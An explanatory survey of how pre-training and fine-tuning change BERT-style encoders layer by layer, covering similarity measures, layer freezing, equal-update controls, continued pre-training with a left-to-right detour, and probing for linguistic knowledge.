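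The effect was generally weaker in the encoders than in the left-to-right models, especially in EuroBERT. Token frequency also mattered less. In the left-to-right models, the input vectors of frequent tokens changed less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. For the two EuroBERTs, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's high masking rate and balanced mixture of languages may be responsible. The models also differ in data and architecture, so the comparison doesn't show whether masked training itself caused the difference.

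They also tracked the smaller EuroBERT, which has 210 million weights, through most of its pre-training. The table shows its effective rank at three depths and the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension for the middle layer.

| Training steps | First layer, effective rank | Middle layer, effective rank | Last layer, effective rank | Middle layer, intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–60,000 | 167 | 164 | 211 | 52 |
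| 70,000–120,000 | 195 | 19 | 188 | 33 |
| 130,000–180,000 | 202 | 3 | 165 | 24 |
| 250,000–300,000 | 199 | 4 | 124 | 32 |
| 430,000–480,000 | 197 | 7 | 119 | 34 |

During pre-training, effective rank rises slightly in the first layer, collapses in the middle layer and declines slowly in the last. Intrinsic dimension falls much less than effective rank in the middle layer, probably because a few directions have come to dominate the variance while the hidden states still vary by smaller amounts along many others. Similarly, a few coordinates with very large values dominate cosine similarities in BERT.

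The decline in the last layer resembles Li and colleagues' compression phase, but the table can't confirm their full sequence of phases. It starts at step 10,000, so it would miss an early collapse, and the last layer shows no expansion before its decline. The numbers also aren't directly comparable with theirs, because Bernas and colleagues analysed the activations of the feed-forward step after reducing them to a set of main directions, while Li and colleagues used the final hidden states.

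In Chen and colleagues' BERTs, intrinsic dimension fell, rose and fell again, a pattern similar to the one in OLMo and Pythia. But the rise, which came between the structure and capabilities onsets, was brief, while the expansion in the left-to-right models lasted much longer. The two studies also measured different properties of different tokens. So there is good evidence that encoders can change in phases, but not that they go through the same three phases as left-to-right models. Measuring effective rank in the early MultiBERT-type checkpoints would test this directly, since they begin at step 10 and cover the whole warm-up.

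## Which layers does further training change, and why those?

Fine-tuning changes BERT's hidden states most in the top layers and least in the bottom ones, and how far down the change reaches depends on the task. Larger weight updates in the top layers seem to explain only part of this difference. In a 2026 experiment that made the updates equal, BERT's upper layers still changed more, though by a smaller factor. In another 2026 experiment, the benefit of further training depended on changes in the lowest layers.

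### How far down do the changes reach?

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks that require different kinds of output. They used MNLI, which has about 433,000 sentence pairs; SQuAD, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles; and dependency parsing, in which the model finds each word's grammatical parent and names the relation between them.

RSA on 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences measured how similar each fine-tuned model was to the original. In all three models, the layers closest to the input hardly changed. The MNLI model stayed closest to the original, with a similarity of 0.84 even at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the original through layer 7, then diverged sharply. The parser began to differ at layers 4 and 5. Similarity in the last layer depended heavily on the form of the output, so it is a poor guide to how deeply a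 task changes the model.

The parsing result is surprising because probes can already read much of a sentence's grammatical structure from pre-trained BERT. Merchant and colleagues point out that the probing results still leave room for improvement, and suggest that building a tree of relations takes several layers. The training setup may also have contributed, since the parser was trained for 20 passes over its data and had a more elaborate head than the other two models, which followed Devlin and colleagues' much shorter training procedure. Without a comparison of parsers trained for different lengths of time, it isn't clear how much of the depth of the changes is due to the task.

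### Freezing and removing layers

RSA shows which layers' hidden states changed, but not whether the task required the change. Merchant and colleagues therefore froze the input table and the bottom layers, which keeps their weights at the pre-trained values, and fine-tuned only the layers above. MNLI accuracy didn't fall significantly until they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD scores fell significantly once three or fewer of the twelve layers could change, and parsing scores fell with fewer layers frozen. The three tasks follow the same order in the RSA results.

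A frozen layer still computes useful features, so this test doesn't show how much processing a task needs. To estimate that, Merchant and colleagues removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model's performance on MNLI and five were enough on SQuAD, but parsing needed more. They conclude that shallow processing can solve most MNLI examples, even though inference between sentences can be very hard in general.

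The truncated models also show that the lower layers can learn a task. Fine-tuning the full model on MNLI barely changes the bottom three layers, but a model with only those three layers can be trained to do nearly as well as one with all twelve.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) ran the opposite test in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* by freezing the top layers. They had found with CKA that fine-tuning changes the top layers most in both BERT and XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in varying orders. They used four GLUE tasks: MNLI, judging the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and spotting duplicate questions (QQP). The table shows their results for BERT.

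| Frozen layers | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 84.05 | 91.40 | 91.00 |
| Bottom six | 93.00 | 84.00 | 91.80 | 90.71 |
| Top six | 91.97 | 82.53 | 90.13 | 90.61 |

Freezing the bottom half lowers scores by at most 0.3 points and saves more than half of the computation for passing gradients back through the model. Freezing the top half is worse on every task, but the largest loss is only about 1.5 points. The upper layers therefore seem to be the better place for the changes, though the lower layers can also work. The table gives a single score for each setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

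### Smaller changes on other text

The RSA scores above come from ordinary Wikipedia sentences. When Merchant and colleagues used held-out examples from MNLI or SQuAD instead, the model fine-tuned on that task differed much more from the original, though still mainly in the top layers. The MNLI score of 0.84 therefore understates how much the model's hidden states change on text like its fine-tuning data.

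The scores hardly changed when the researchers used the training examples, so memorisation doesn't explain the difference. They also found similar trends with single sentences, using only the first sentence of each MNLI pair and the question from each SQuAD example.

Merchant and colleagues describe this as a weaker effect on text from outside the task's domain. SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so "domain" must mean more than subject matter there. The difference may come from the form of the input, such as the presence of a question. Either way, the measured change in a layer after fine-tuning depends on the text used.

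### How changes add up across layers

In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger, 24-layer BERT model on MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They compared attention before and after fine-tuning using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The attention weights changed little in the lower and middle layers but drastically in the last ones.

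The SVCCA distance between the original and fine-tuned hidden states also grew with depth, but this increase was already visible in the middle layers. Hao and colleagues point out that the hidden states in higher layers have passed through more transformations. A hidden state can change because its own layer's weights changed or because its input did:

h′(l) = F′(l)(h′(l − 1))

Here F(l) is the function that layer l computes, h(l) is its output, and the prime marks the fine-tuned version. Even if fine-tuning left F(l) unchanged, h(l) would change whenever h(l − 1) did.

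Hidden states can change more in later layers even if fine-tuning changes every layer equally. Suppose the input table and each of BERT-base's 12 layers add a change of one unit, in unrelated directions, and every layer passes on the changes from below. The total change is then √2 units after layer 1 and √13 after layer 12, or about 2.5 times as large. This is only a rough guide, because real layers can amplify or dampen what they receive.

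To separate changes in a layer itself from changes passed up from earlier layers, Hao and colleagues restored the original weights of one layer at a time in the fine-tuned model and measured how far the final hidden states moved. Restoring any single layer from 0 to 10 had little effect, while restoring a middle or late layer had more. This is stronger evidence than the rising distances are that fine-tuning concentrates its useful changes in the upper half. But the experiment restored layers individually, so the lower layers could still matter in combination.

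The upper layers also differed most between fine-tuning runs. When Hao and colleagues repeated fine-tuning on MNLI and SST-2 with another seed, the attention weights were similar in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. The SVCCA distance between the two runs also increased most near the top. Some of the change in the upper layers is therefore due to chance, and hidden states may differ between runs without any benefit to the task.

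Even large changes can preserve much of the original arrangement. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) grouped words by their labels, such as part of speech, and measured the distances between the groups in BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of distances correlated above 0.5 even in the higher layers. In a two-dimensional projection, the movements of the group centres covered about 4 by 6 units at layer 2 and 25 by 20 at layer 12. Zhou and Srikumar say their analysis doesn't explain why the higher layers change more.

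### Do the top layers just receive larger updates?

Training passes gradients back from the loss, layer by layer, to compute how each weight should change. If the gradients shrink along the way, the lower layers receive a weaker signal. Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the overall pattern, although they stress that how deep the changes reach differs between tasks. A reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper called the pattern a natural consequence of back-propagation, and Wu and colleagues agreed. If this explanation is complete, the pattern reflects the training procedure and not where BERT stores particular information.

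The optimizer complicates this explanation. BERT is usually fine-tuned with a version of Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a layer with small but consistent gradients can still receive updates of normal size. A fair test of the explanation has to control the size of the updates directly.

ALBERT provides a partial check because its layers share one set of weights and so receive the same update. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA to compare the layers of fine-tuned models. In ALBERT, the later layers still formed a cluster with similar hidden states, and their CLS vectors remained similar when the researchers fine-tuned the same pre-trained model again with a different seed. Larger updates near the top can't have produced this cluster. But a cluster within the fine-tuned model doesn't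 show how far each layer moved from its pre-trained state.

Billa tested the explanation directly in April 2026, in a study of 240 training runs on 15 models. Billa measured the Procrustes distance between the original and trained hidden states at seven depths, from 10% of the way up to the top layer, and fitted a straight line:

change = slope × relative depth + constant

A positive slope means the hidden states change more in layers closer to the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without the control. These runs included a state-space model and a recurrent network as well as Transformers, so the pattern isn't specific to BERT or to masked training.

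The control, called equal-step, rescales the update to each layer after every training step:

new W = old W + 0.001 × (‖old W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

W stands for all the weights in one layer, and ΔW is the update that the optimizer computes for them. If the optimizer would change layer 2's weights by 0.01% and layer 12's by 0.1%, the control multiplies the first update by ten and leaves the second unchanged. Each layer's weights then change by 0.1% of their size, in the same direction as the optimizer's original update.

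### BERT under equal updates

Billa trained BERT-base on Wikipedia sentences with four self-supervised objectives, which need no human labels. Two were ordinary MLM and recovering longer masked spans. The third, a contrastive objective called SimCSE, runs each sentence through the model twice, with a different random set of activations zeroed each time. It trains the model to make the two resulting vectors closer to each other than to the vectors of other sentences. The fourth, Barlow Twins, also compares two versions of a sentence, but it trains the model to make matching coordinates of their vectors agree and different coordinates uncorrelated.

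The table shows the slopes with and without the control. The last two columns, calculated from Billa's distances, compare the change in the top layer with the change at the lowest depth measured.

| Objective | Slope, ordinary updates | Slope, equal updates | Top-to-bottom ratio, ordinary | Top-to-bottom ratio, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLM | 0.265 | 0.238 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Masked spans | 0.234 | 0.239 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
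| SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.639 | 0.666 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

BERT's slope remains for every objective with the control, so larger updates near the top can't be the whole explanation. But the control matters more than the slope alone shows. For MLM, it raised the distance from 0.066 to 0.292 at the lowest depth and from 0.330 to 0.512 at the top. The difference between the two depths stayed almost the same, but the ratio fell from 5 to less than 2, so much of the relative concentration in the upper layers disappeared.

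A straight line also fits some of the results poorly. With SimCSE and equal updates, the distance doubles from 0.509 to 1.02 between the first two depths. From 60% of the way up, it stays between 1.22 and 1.26. The maximum possible Procrustes distance is about 1.41, so it has little room to increase further.

Billa takes a slope that remains when weight updates are equal across layers as a sign of structure in the model beyond the size of the updates. That structure could simply be the order of the layers, since each layer still receives the changes from the layers below it. The ratios under equal updates are between 1.8 and 2.6, close to the 2.5 in the rough calculation above, where every layer changes equally and the changes add up.

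Another of Billa's runs shows this inheritance. With the weights of the bottom six layers frozen during MLM training, the hidden states 40% of the way up still changed by 0.090, compared with 0.113 in the ordinary run. The change presumably began in the input table and passed through the frozen layers. A layer's hidden states can therefore change almost as much as usual even if its own weights don't change.

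The ordinary runs also went through the data three times, compared with once for the equal-step runs, and their learning rate fell by 5% per layer from top to bottom. The learning-rate difference probably matters little, because Billa's distances for MLM with the same learning rate in every layer give a slope of about 0.26. The difference in total change is harder to rule out, since the equal-step runs changed BERT more at every depth.

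None of the four objectives is a labelled task like those in the earlier studies. No study has yet tested whether BERT's slope for MNLI or parsing would persist under equal updates.

### Other models and objectives

The same control gave mixed results in four small left-to-right models. In OPT and GPT-2, each layer's feed-forward step follows attention, as in BERT. Under equal updates, the slope for ordinary LM training rose from 0.208 to 0.296 in OPT and from 0.513 to 0.605 in GPT-2. CodeGen and Pythia run the two steps in parallel on the same input. The slope fell from 0.272 to 0.160 in CodeGen and from 0.131 to zero in Pythia.

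With SimCSE, the slope disappeared or became negative in all four left-to-right models. Billa attributes this to the very small gradients that contrastive training produces in their lower layers. Equal-step enlarges even the small updates from these gradients, so the changes in the lower layers may mostly reflect noise. This limits the control, because it shows what happens when every layer has to move, including layers that the objective would otherwise change little.

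The division between the two designs also didn't hold in larger models. With equal updates and LM training, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights had a slope of 0.265, while an OPT model with 1.3 billion had a slope of only 0.099. Billa therefore treats the depth pattern as a combination of effects that depends on the model's architecture, objective and size.

Encoders seem to spread their changes over more layers than some left-to-right models. In Billa's runs without the control, the top layer accounted for 41% of the total change in CKA across the seven depths in BERT-base and 37% in RoBERTa. The share was 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT, but 47% in Pythia, which is also a left-to-right model, so the direction of attention can't be the only cause.

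The objective also affects how many layers have to change. Billa trained only the top layers of BERT for 2,000 steps and looked for the smallest number of layers that brought the loss within 5% of full training. Next-sentence prediction needed one layer, MLM needed six and SimCSE needed all twelve. Freezing the lower layers, which worked well for the GLUE tasks, would therefore be a poor choice for SimCSE.

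The layers that change most need not be the ones that matter most for a task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found this in four left-to-right models.

### A left-to-right detour

The lowest layers are essential in a case that Touchent and de la Clergerie reported in May 2026. They adapted ModernBERT-type encoders to medical text through continued pre-training, which is further training on unlabelled text. The usual method is to continue with MLM, but they switched to LM for most of the training and then returned to MLM.

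Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had already found that this order helps when encoders are trained from scratch. Touchent and de la Clergerie asked whether it also helps an encoder that has already been trained, and which layers account for any improvement.

The main experiments used a French encoder with 22 layers, numbered 0 to 21. It trained on 10 billion tokens of medical text with LM, then on another billion with MLM. The baseline used MLM throughout, with the same text and amount of computation. Other runs repeated the LM version with some layers frozen in one of the two phases. The scores are averages over eight French medical tasks, each with nine fine-tuning seeds.

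| Continued pre-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| MLM throughout | 58.9 |
| LM, then MLM | 61.6 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen during LM | 59.3 |
| Layers 8–14 frozen during LM | 61.2 |
| Layers 0–7 frozen during the final MLM phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest eight layers during the LM phase removed most of the benefit, and the remaining advantage over the baseline wasn't statistically significant. Freezing the middle layers made little difference. Freezing the lowest layers during the final phase also made little difference, so their useful changes must already have happened during the LM phase.

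This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect on later tasks. However, they didn't include a control that froze layers 0 to 7 in the MLM baseline. If that also lowered the score, the lowest layers might be important for learning medical text in general, rather than for a benefit specific to LM. The experiment also didn't freeze layers 15 to 21, so it didn't test whether the top layers are necessary too.

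Touchent and de la Clergerie think LM affects the lower layers more because it learns from every token, whereas their MLM baseline learned from 30% of tokens in the main phase. Another possible explanation is that layers trained to combine context from both sides can no longer use later tokens after the switch, starting with the first layer. Masked training with attention restricted to earlier tokens could help separate the two explanations.

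The benefit was smaller in English, at 0.3 to 0.8 points depending on the model's size and amount of training. The English ModernBERT's original pre-training data probably included scientific text, while the French model's was general web text. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that the lower layers therefore had less left to learn about medical language in English.

### How much of the difference is chance?

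The detour's effect on the hidden states also persisted after the return to MLM. The French model's hidden states differed from the MLM baseline's by 56.5% (1 minus CKA, averaged over the layers), and the difference stayed nearly constant during 8 billion more tokens of MLM training.

But most of that 56.5% difference arises even without a detour. Touchent and de la Clergerie also compared two models trained with MLM on the same text in the same order, using different seeds. Only the masked tokens and the numbers that dropout set to zero varied, yet the two models differed by 49.7%. The detour raised the overall difference by only about 7 percentage points.

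The effect is much clearer in individual layers. For each layer, they divided the difference between the two objectives by the difference between the two seeds:

ratio(l) = (1 − CKA between LM-then-MLM and MLM) / (1 − CKA between two MLM seeds)

The ratio was between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7 and close to 1 in the layers above. The upper layers changed a great deal under both objectives, but they differed about as much between seeds as between objectives. This is consistent with Billa's finding that hidden states change most near the output, but the largest changes weren't the ones that distinguished the better model.

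The exact ratios may be misleading because a high ratio can come from a small difference divided by an even smaller one. If two seeds differ by 0.01 at some layer and two objectives by 0.2, the ratio is 20, although the hidden states remain very similar. The estimate of seed noise also comes from only one pair of models. The researchers averaged the hidden states over each text and used only 500 texts, fewer than the model's 768 dimensions, so CKA probably overstates similarity in both comparisons.

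Finally, Touchent and de la Clergerie tried to transfer the benefit between finished models by copying groups of layers from the LM-then-MLM model into the MLM baseline. They tested the result on a French diagnosis task, where the two original models were 7.1 points apart. Copying the lowest eight layers lowered the baseline's score by 0.9 points, while copying the middle layers raised it by 2.5, the largest gain of any group. The lowest layers had to change during training for the detour to help, but their new weights didn't help without the upper layers that had adapted to them.

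## What does fine-tuning add to the hidden states, and what does it erase?

Fine-tuning erases little of the linguistic information that BERT learned in pre-training, although some of it becomes harder to extract from the top layers. It mostly adds distance between the hidden states of examples with different labels in the new task. The evidence comes largely from probes, which can show what information the hidden states contain but not whether the fine-tuned model uses it.

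### Eight linguistic properties before and after

Merchant and colleagues probed BERT-base for eight properties before and after fine-tuning it on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. They used edge probing, in which a small neural network predicts a label from the frozen hidden states of one or two stretches of text. For example, it might have to label "my dog" as a noun phrase.

Six of the properties also appear in the studies of pre-training. The other two are proto-roles, such as whether a participant in an event acted on purpose, and relations between two things in a sentence, such as cause and effect. For comparison, Merchant and colleagues also probed BERT's context-free vectors at layer 0 and a BERT with random weights. The table gives the original BERT's F1 score and the difference in points for each of the other cases.

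| Property | Original BERT | Context-free vectors | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependency relations | 95.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | −6.6 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
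| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Proto-roles | 84.6 | −6.6 | −12.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered 21 of the 24 scores, but never by more than 3 points, while the two baselines scored 6 to 41 points below the original. Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns a new one.

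About half of the losses are within the variation between fine-tuning runs, roughly 0.7 points, but the largest exceed it. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowers the score for semantic roles by 2.9 points, about a fifth of the 13.6 points that context adds. Most of the gain from context therefore remains, though the loss is larger than the small drop in F1 suggests.

Fine-tuning on parsing raised the score for constituents by over 4 points, although the model was trained on links between words and not on phrases. Links and phrases are closely related ways to describe the same sentence structure. The model lost the most on relations, which depend more on meaning.

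### Reading a parse tree from distances

Edge probing tests whether a classifier can name a grammatical relation. Merchant and colleagues also used the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019 to test whether distances between hidden states match distances in a parse tree. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "my dog is hairy", "dog" and "is" depend on "hairy", and "my" depends on "dog", so the path from "my" to "is" has three links.

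The probe learns a matrix B that makes the squared distances between hidden states as close as possible to these numbers:

‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

For this sentence, a perfect fit needs only three dimensions. If B moves "hairy" to (0,0,0), "dog" to (1,0,0), "is" to (0,1,0) and "my" to (1,0,1), the squared distance between "my" and "is" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which equals the number of links between them. The other five pairs also match. Another version of the probe uses the squared length ‖B h(i)‖² to predict a word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the main word. The same coordinates give 0 for "hairy", 1 for "dog" and "is", and 2 for "my".

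Fine-tuning on parsing improved the match between predicted and true distances in the parse tree from about layer 5 upwards. Fine-tuning on MNLI and SQuAD made the match slightly worse, mainly in the last layer. Merchant and colleagues found a larger drop when they used the predicted distances to reconstruct the tree or pick out its main word than when they correlated them with the true distances. This makes sense because a small shift in the distances can change which word comes out as the main one while leaving most of the correlation intact.

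### Gains that come from the choice of vector

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found larger changes when they probed whole sentences. They trained linear probes at each layer to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, as in "my is dog hairy", whether two clauses had been swapped, and whether a random noun or verb had replaced the original one. The input to each probe was a single vector per sentence, either the hidden state of CLS or the average over all tokens.

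The largest effects were on word order. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over layers 7 to 12 after fine-tuning on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) or SST-2 (judging its sentiment).

| Model | CoLA, probe on CLS | CoLA, probe on average | SST-2, probe on CLS | SST-2, probe on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
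| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Much of the grammatical information that probes find in CLS after fine-tuning on CoLA was already present in the other tokens. Fine-tuning made it available in CLS, which the task head uses. At least two-thirds of the improvement disappears when the probe reads the average of the token vectors instead of CLS, and even the improved CLS vectors did not significantly outperform the averaged vectors of the original models.

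Mosbach and colleagues found that after RoBERTa was fine-tuned on CoLA, the CLS token's attention was spread over many more tokens in the last three layers. This change was small when they gave the task head the average of the tokens' hidden states instead of the CLS state.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to dismiss, because they also appear in the averaged vectors. Mosbach and colleagues also reattached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models. BERT and RoBERTa had both become worse at predicting masked words, and the decline was larger after SST-2 than after CoLA. Restoring the original weights of the last layers undid the damage, which suggests that it was concentrated in those layers.

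But the old prediction layer can fail merely because the coordinates have changed. A newly trained linear probe avoids this problem, but it can miss information that now takes a more complex classifier to extract. Mosbach and colleagues say they can't tell whether fine-tuning removed the knowledge or only made it impossible for a linear probe to read.

### Knowledge that survives only in lower layers

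In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks. They trained a linear probe at every layer to predict each word's part of speech, its semantic tag and where it falls in a short phrase.

On most tasks, BERT kept this knowledge in full up to about layer 9, but on MNLI the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In RoBERTa and XLNet, it began around layer 5 and was much steeper. At worst, accuracy fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and more than 70% in XLNet.

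Even in these models, fine-tuning didn't erase the knowledge altogether. Durrani and colleagues ranked all 9,984 coordinates of a model's hidden states, 768 in each of 13 layers, by their importance for predicting part of speech. A probe using only the top 5% was at least 94.7% accurate in every fine-tuned model. With the bottom 5%, accuracy stayed at 93.9% or higher in BERT, but fell from 95.3% to 60.4% in RoBERTa after fine-tuning on SST-2 and from 91.2% to 10.3% in XLNet after fine-tuning on QNLI. Before fine-tuning, the information was so redundant that a probe could use almost any coordinates. Fine-tuning removed much of this redundancy in RoBERTa and XLNet but little in BERT.

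After fine-tuning on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, the upper layers preserved linguistic knowledge, but they lost more of it after SST-2, QNLI and MNLI. Durrani and colleagues suggest that some tasks need this knowledge more than others. The difference could also come from the amount of training, since the first three tasks have roughly 2,500 to 6,000 training examples each and the other three have at least 67,000. Because every task used the same settings, the larger datasets also meant many more weight updates. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples from each task would help separate the two explanations.

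The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the probes, as with semantic roles in ALBERT and RoBERTa. Edge probing normally combines several layers, while the Mosbach and Durrani teams used linear probes on single layers. A single-layer probe can show a loss even if the knowledge remains elsewhere in the model. Merchant and colleagues also studied only BERT, which lost the least of the models Durrani and colleagues compared.

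Left-to-right models show a similar pattern. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes to examine information about a text's authorship before and after post-training, the further training that chatbots receive after pre-training. Probe accuracy changed little at the positions of the text itself. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, accuracy fell in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. As in BERT, a change at the position used for the answer doesn't necessarily mean that information has disappeared elsewhere.

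### How different labels move apart

If most of the old information remains, the better performance on the new task must have another explanation. Zhou and Srikumar looked for one in the geometry of the hidden states of five BERT models, which ranged from 2 to 12 layers. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks: identifying parts of speech, dependency relations, the function of prepositions, the role of prepositions, and the type of answer a question calls for. In "she works at a bank", the function of "at" is to express a place, but its role is to introduce an employer.

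They used two probing techniques. One was an ordinary probe, here a small neural network. The other, DirectProbe, sorts the labelled examples into clusters. Each cluster contains only one label and covers all the space between its members, and no two clusters may overlap.

Suppose each film review's hidden state is a single number, with two positive reviews at −2 and 2 and a negative one at 0. The positive reviews can't share a cluster because the negative one lies between them, so DirectProbe finds three clusters for two labels. No single threshold separates positive from negative. If fine-tuning moves both positive reviews to the same side of the negative one, two clusters are enough and one threshold can separate the labels.

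This simplification was greatest in the smallest model, BERT-tiny. For part of speech, the number of clusters in its last layer fell from 3,936 to 20, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.7%. For the 50 question types, BERT-base went from 162 clusters to 51, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.4%.

On the other four tasks, BERT-base already had one cluster per label before fine-tuning, so a linear classifier could separate the examples perfectly. Fine-tuning still moved the clusters farther apart, which might help classify new examples. For instance, if two positive reviews are at 1 and 2 and two negative ones are at −1 and −2, a threshold at 0 classifies all four correctly. If fine-tuning moves them to 3, 4, −3 and −4, the gap between the labels widens from 2 to 6. A new positive review 1.5 below the lowest known one would then be at 1.5, on the right side of the threshold,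 instead of at −0.5, on the wrong side.

This assumes that new reviews are no more scattered than before. Multiplying every number by three would also triple the gap, but the new review would move too and stay on the wrong side. Zhou and Srikumar found that the labels largely kept their original arrangement, but their clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so uniform stretching can't account for the change.

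Their best evidence that the distances matter comes from fine-tuning BERT-base on one task and probing it for another. The table shows the results for the functions of prepositions.

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest other label | Accuracy for preposition function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.8% |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition role | +1.02 | 88.5% |
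| Part of speech | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training for it pulls together even prepositions with different functions. The resulting loss of 4.5 points is larger than any of the losses Merchant and colleagues found. Fine-tuning may therefore erase a distinction most readily when the new task gives the examples on both sides of it the same label. Four results can't establish a general rule, but they fit the idea that distance and accuracy change together.

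### The case where fine-tuning hurt

In one case, fine-tuning made the hidden states worse for the task it was meant to improve, lowering BERT-small's accuracy on preposition function from 86.3% to 85.1%. To look for a cause, Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between label clusters separately in the training and test data, then correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44 after fine-tuning, the lowest value for BERT-small on any task. Fine-tuning had apparently arranged the training examples in a way that didn't carry over well to new ones.

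The correlation also fell when fine-tuning helped. For part of speech in the same model, it fell from 0.96 to 0.72, so a moderate divergence does no obvious harm. Zhou and Srikumar found only this one exception in their experiments and did not establish its cause.

Fine-tuning also groups examples only so tightly. Image classifiers trained for a very long time can show neural collapse, in which the hidden states of all examples in a class converge towards a single point. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tested for this in BERT-base, with three seeds, on MNLI and CivilComments, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. In BERT, hidden states for different labels can move apart while those for the same label still differ considerably, so they can also encode other information.

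### One question on its way to an answer

Fine-tuning for classification moves the hidden states of different labels apart. In question answering, the model has to single out a few words in a passage. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) followed this through the layers in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*. They reduced the hidden states of every token in a question and its passage to two dimensions and plotted them layer by layer. Clustering the full vectors gave results that agreed with the plots.

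One of their examples from SQuAD is the question "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?". The passage is about detention in schools. In a BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, the tokens went through four stages:

1. At the second layer, they grouped by topic, with words about school in one place and countries in another.
2. In the middle layers, "detention", "schools" and the countries that use this punishment came together, so the grouping now reflected what the passage says about them.
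3. Further up, the tokens of the question moved next to the sentence that contains the answer.
4. In the last layer, "detention" stood apart, and most of the earlier groups had dissolved.

The plots also help explain mistakes. When the model wrongly answered "lectures" to another question, the question's tokens had already moved next to the wrong sentence in an earlier layer. When the model had little confidence in its answer, the tokens often stayed in one large group across the layers.

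These are individual examples, so van Aken and colleagues also trained edge probes at each layer. Probes for recognising names peaked at earlier layers than those for coreference and relations between entities, and probes for identifying the relevant sentence kept improving towards the top. BERT-base without fine-tuning gave nearly the same results for names, coreference and relations, so it is probable that the early stages come from pre-training and that fine-tuning adds the final separation of the answer. Plotting the same question in the original BERT would test this more directly.

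The probes also show that fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the same property depending on the task. From layer 5 upwards, the SQuAD model was better than the original at recognising what type of answer a question calls for. A model fine-tuned on bAbI, a set of simple artificial stories, became worse at this. Question type helps little in bAbI because the wording of the sentences already reveals the possible answers. A 24-layer BERT fine-tuned on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, also lost much of the information about names and coreference in its last layers.

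### Individual features and individual training steps

Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, used sparse autoencoders to try to identify what BERT-base gains from fine-tuning. These are small networks that convert a hidden state into a list of features and then reconstruct the state from that list, with a penalty that keeps most features near zero. Nadipalli fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, app reviews and news headlines, then inspected the three most variable features at layers 3, 6 and 12.

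After fine-tuning on film reviews, features at layer 3 responded strongly to words such as "plot" and "director", even though a cosine similarity of almost 1 between the original and fine-tuned models had suggested that the early layers barely changed. Features at layer 12 distinguished positive from negative sentiment.

Both measurements have weaknesses. Nadipalli averaged the hidden states over a whole dataset before computing the cosine, so equal and opposite shifts in positive and negative reviews can cancel out. The features are also hard to compare because the original and fine-tuned models had separate autoencoders. The original BERT may have had a "director" feature that wasn't among the three Nadipalli inspected. Crosscoders avoid this problem because they use the same features for both models.

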